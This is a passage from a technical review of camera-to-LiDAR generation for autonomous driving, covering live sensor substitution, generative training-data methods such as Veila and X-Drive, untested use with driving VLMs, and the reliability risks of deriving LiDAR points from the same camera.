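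The longest reported failure is a complete LiDAR loss lasting 45.2 seconds in dense city traffic, with a map mIoU of 81.9 and a Chamfer distance of 0.127 metres. A baseline without generated data averaged a map mIoU of 58.3 over all the failures, but the paper doesn't give its score for this one. The long duration probably added little difficulty, because the translator keeps receiving new camera images. Unlike a repair based on old frames, which gets worse every second, it should work about as well after 45 seconds as after five.

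Some details of these tests are puzzling. The paper identifies the LiDAR as a Continental ARS540, which is a radar. It also reports a map mIoU of 83.4 after a complete loss of the cameras, although every step of the generator it describes starts from a camera image. For nuScenes, it shows the front-left and front-right cameras as the stereo pair, but they point about 110 degrees apart and each cover about 70 degrees, so their views don't overlap. The framework is a reasonable design for live substitution, but these results are weak evidence of how well it works.

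### LiDAR scans made for training

Most other work on camera-to-LiDAR generation aims to produce cheap training data. *Veila* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to generate a full 360-degree scan from one camera image. For each LiDAR pulse direction, the model projects points at several possible distances into the image and collects the image features there. One frozen network provides information about what the objects are, another provides information about depth, and the model learns how much to rely on each in different parts of the image.

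The photograph shows only the road ahead, so the model has to generate the rear half of the scan without an image of what is there. An attention layer keeps the two halves consistent with each other. The rear halves look fairly realistic by a measure that, like FID, compares whole collections of scans, so it doesn't show whether a lorry in a given scan was actually behind the car.

Whether generated scans match a real street hardly matters for training. When Liu and colleagues added 10,000 scans from Veila to 1 per cent of a labelled LiDAR dataset, a segmentation network's score rose from 40.4 to 55.0. Scans from R2DM, a generator that doesn't use a photograph, raised it to 53.4. Most of the gain therefore came from having additional realistic scans. With 20 per cent of the labelled data, Veila's scans added only 0.2 points.

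*X-DRIVE* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) generates six camera images and a LiDAR scan together. Two diffusion models, one for each sensor type, exchange features as they remove noise, so that a car in the images also appears in the scan. Adding 1,400 generated scenes to 1,400 real ones raised a detector's mean average precision from 56.3 to 57.6.

X-Drive can also take real camera images and generate only the LiDAR scan, which is closer to what a car with a failed LiDAR would need. In the tests, however, the model also receives a text description and the 3D boxes of objects in the scene. A car on the road would have to find those boxes itself, and LiDAR is one of the main sensors for that. X-Drive also generates each scene separately, so an object could shift or vanish from one scan to the next. *Genesis* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses that problem by generating matching sequences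 of video and LiDAR.

Neither Veila nor X-Drive reports how long it takes to generate a scan, because a training set can be generated overnight, but a car on the road can't wait even one second. Speed may be easier to achieve than faithfulness to the real scene, since *Into the LidarVerse* (2026) describes a LiDAR generator that runs in real time. An invented lorry is a good training example if it is labelled as a lorry, but on the road it could make the car brake unnecessarily, and a real lorry missing from the scan could cause a crash.

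### No test with a driving VLM

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have given generated LiDAR points to a driving VLM that accepts LiDAR. The AppleVLM test removes the LiDAR without replacing it, and the main LVLDrive experiments compare versions trained with different sensors.

AppleVLM would be a good model to test first because its score drops sharply without LiDAR. If generated points raised the score from 33.6 to 45, for example, they would recover a little under half of the loss. The test should include points generated from a different scene as a control. It should also include a version of AppleVLM trained to drive without LiDAR, since Grace-BEV shows how much of the loss can come from a model's dependence on a sensor rather than from the missing information.

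### Two inputs from one sensor

Kirchner and colleagues describe the usual approach, in which cars carry several kinds of sensor so that one can compensate when another fails. Points generated from a camera image can't compensate for the camera's failures. If glare hides a pedestrian in the image, the pedestrian will probably be missing from the points too.

Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss one pedestrian in 100, independently. Both would miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 cases. If the LiDAR points are instead generated from the camera image, the combined system could miss one in 100, a hundred times as many. Real sensors' errors aren't fully independent, so the true difference would be smaller, but a fusion model that still treats the two inputs as independent evidence will be too confident.

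Generated points also prevent the software from using LiDAR to detect a frozen camera, because points generated from an old image still line up with that image. The software should therefore mark the scan as generated, leave it out of any comparison between sensors, and apply the speed limits meant for a car with no working LiDAR.

Uncertainty estimates help only partly, because they come from the same images. Lu and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.021 in clear weather, 0.071 in dense fog and 0.089 in snow and ice, although they also state that it stayed below 0.06 in all conditions. Fog and heavy rain can degrade both the LiDAR and the cameras, so the substitute is least reliable in some of the conditions that make it necessary. It works best when the LiDAR has an electrical or mechanical fault on a clear day, when the cameras have a good view of the road.
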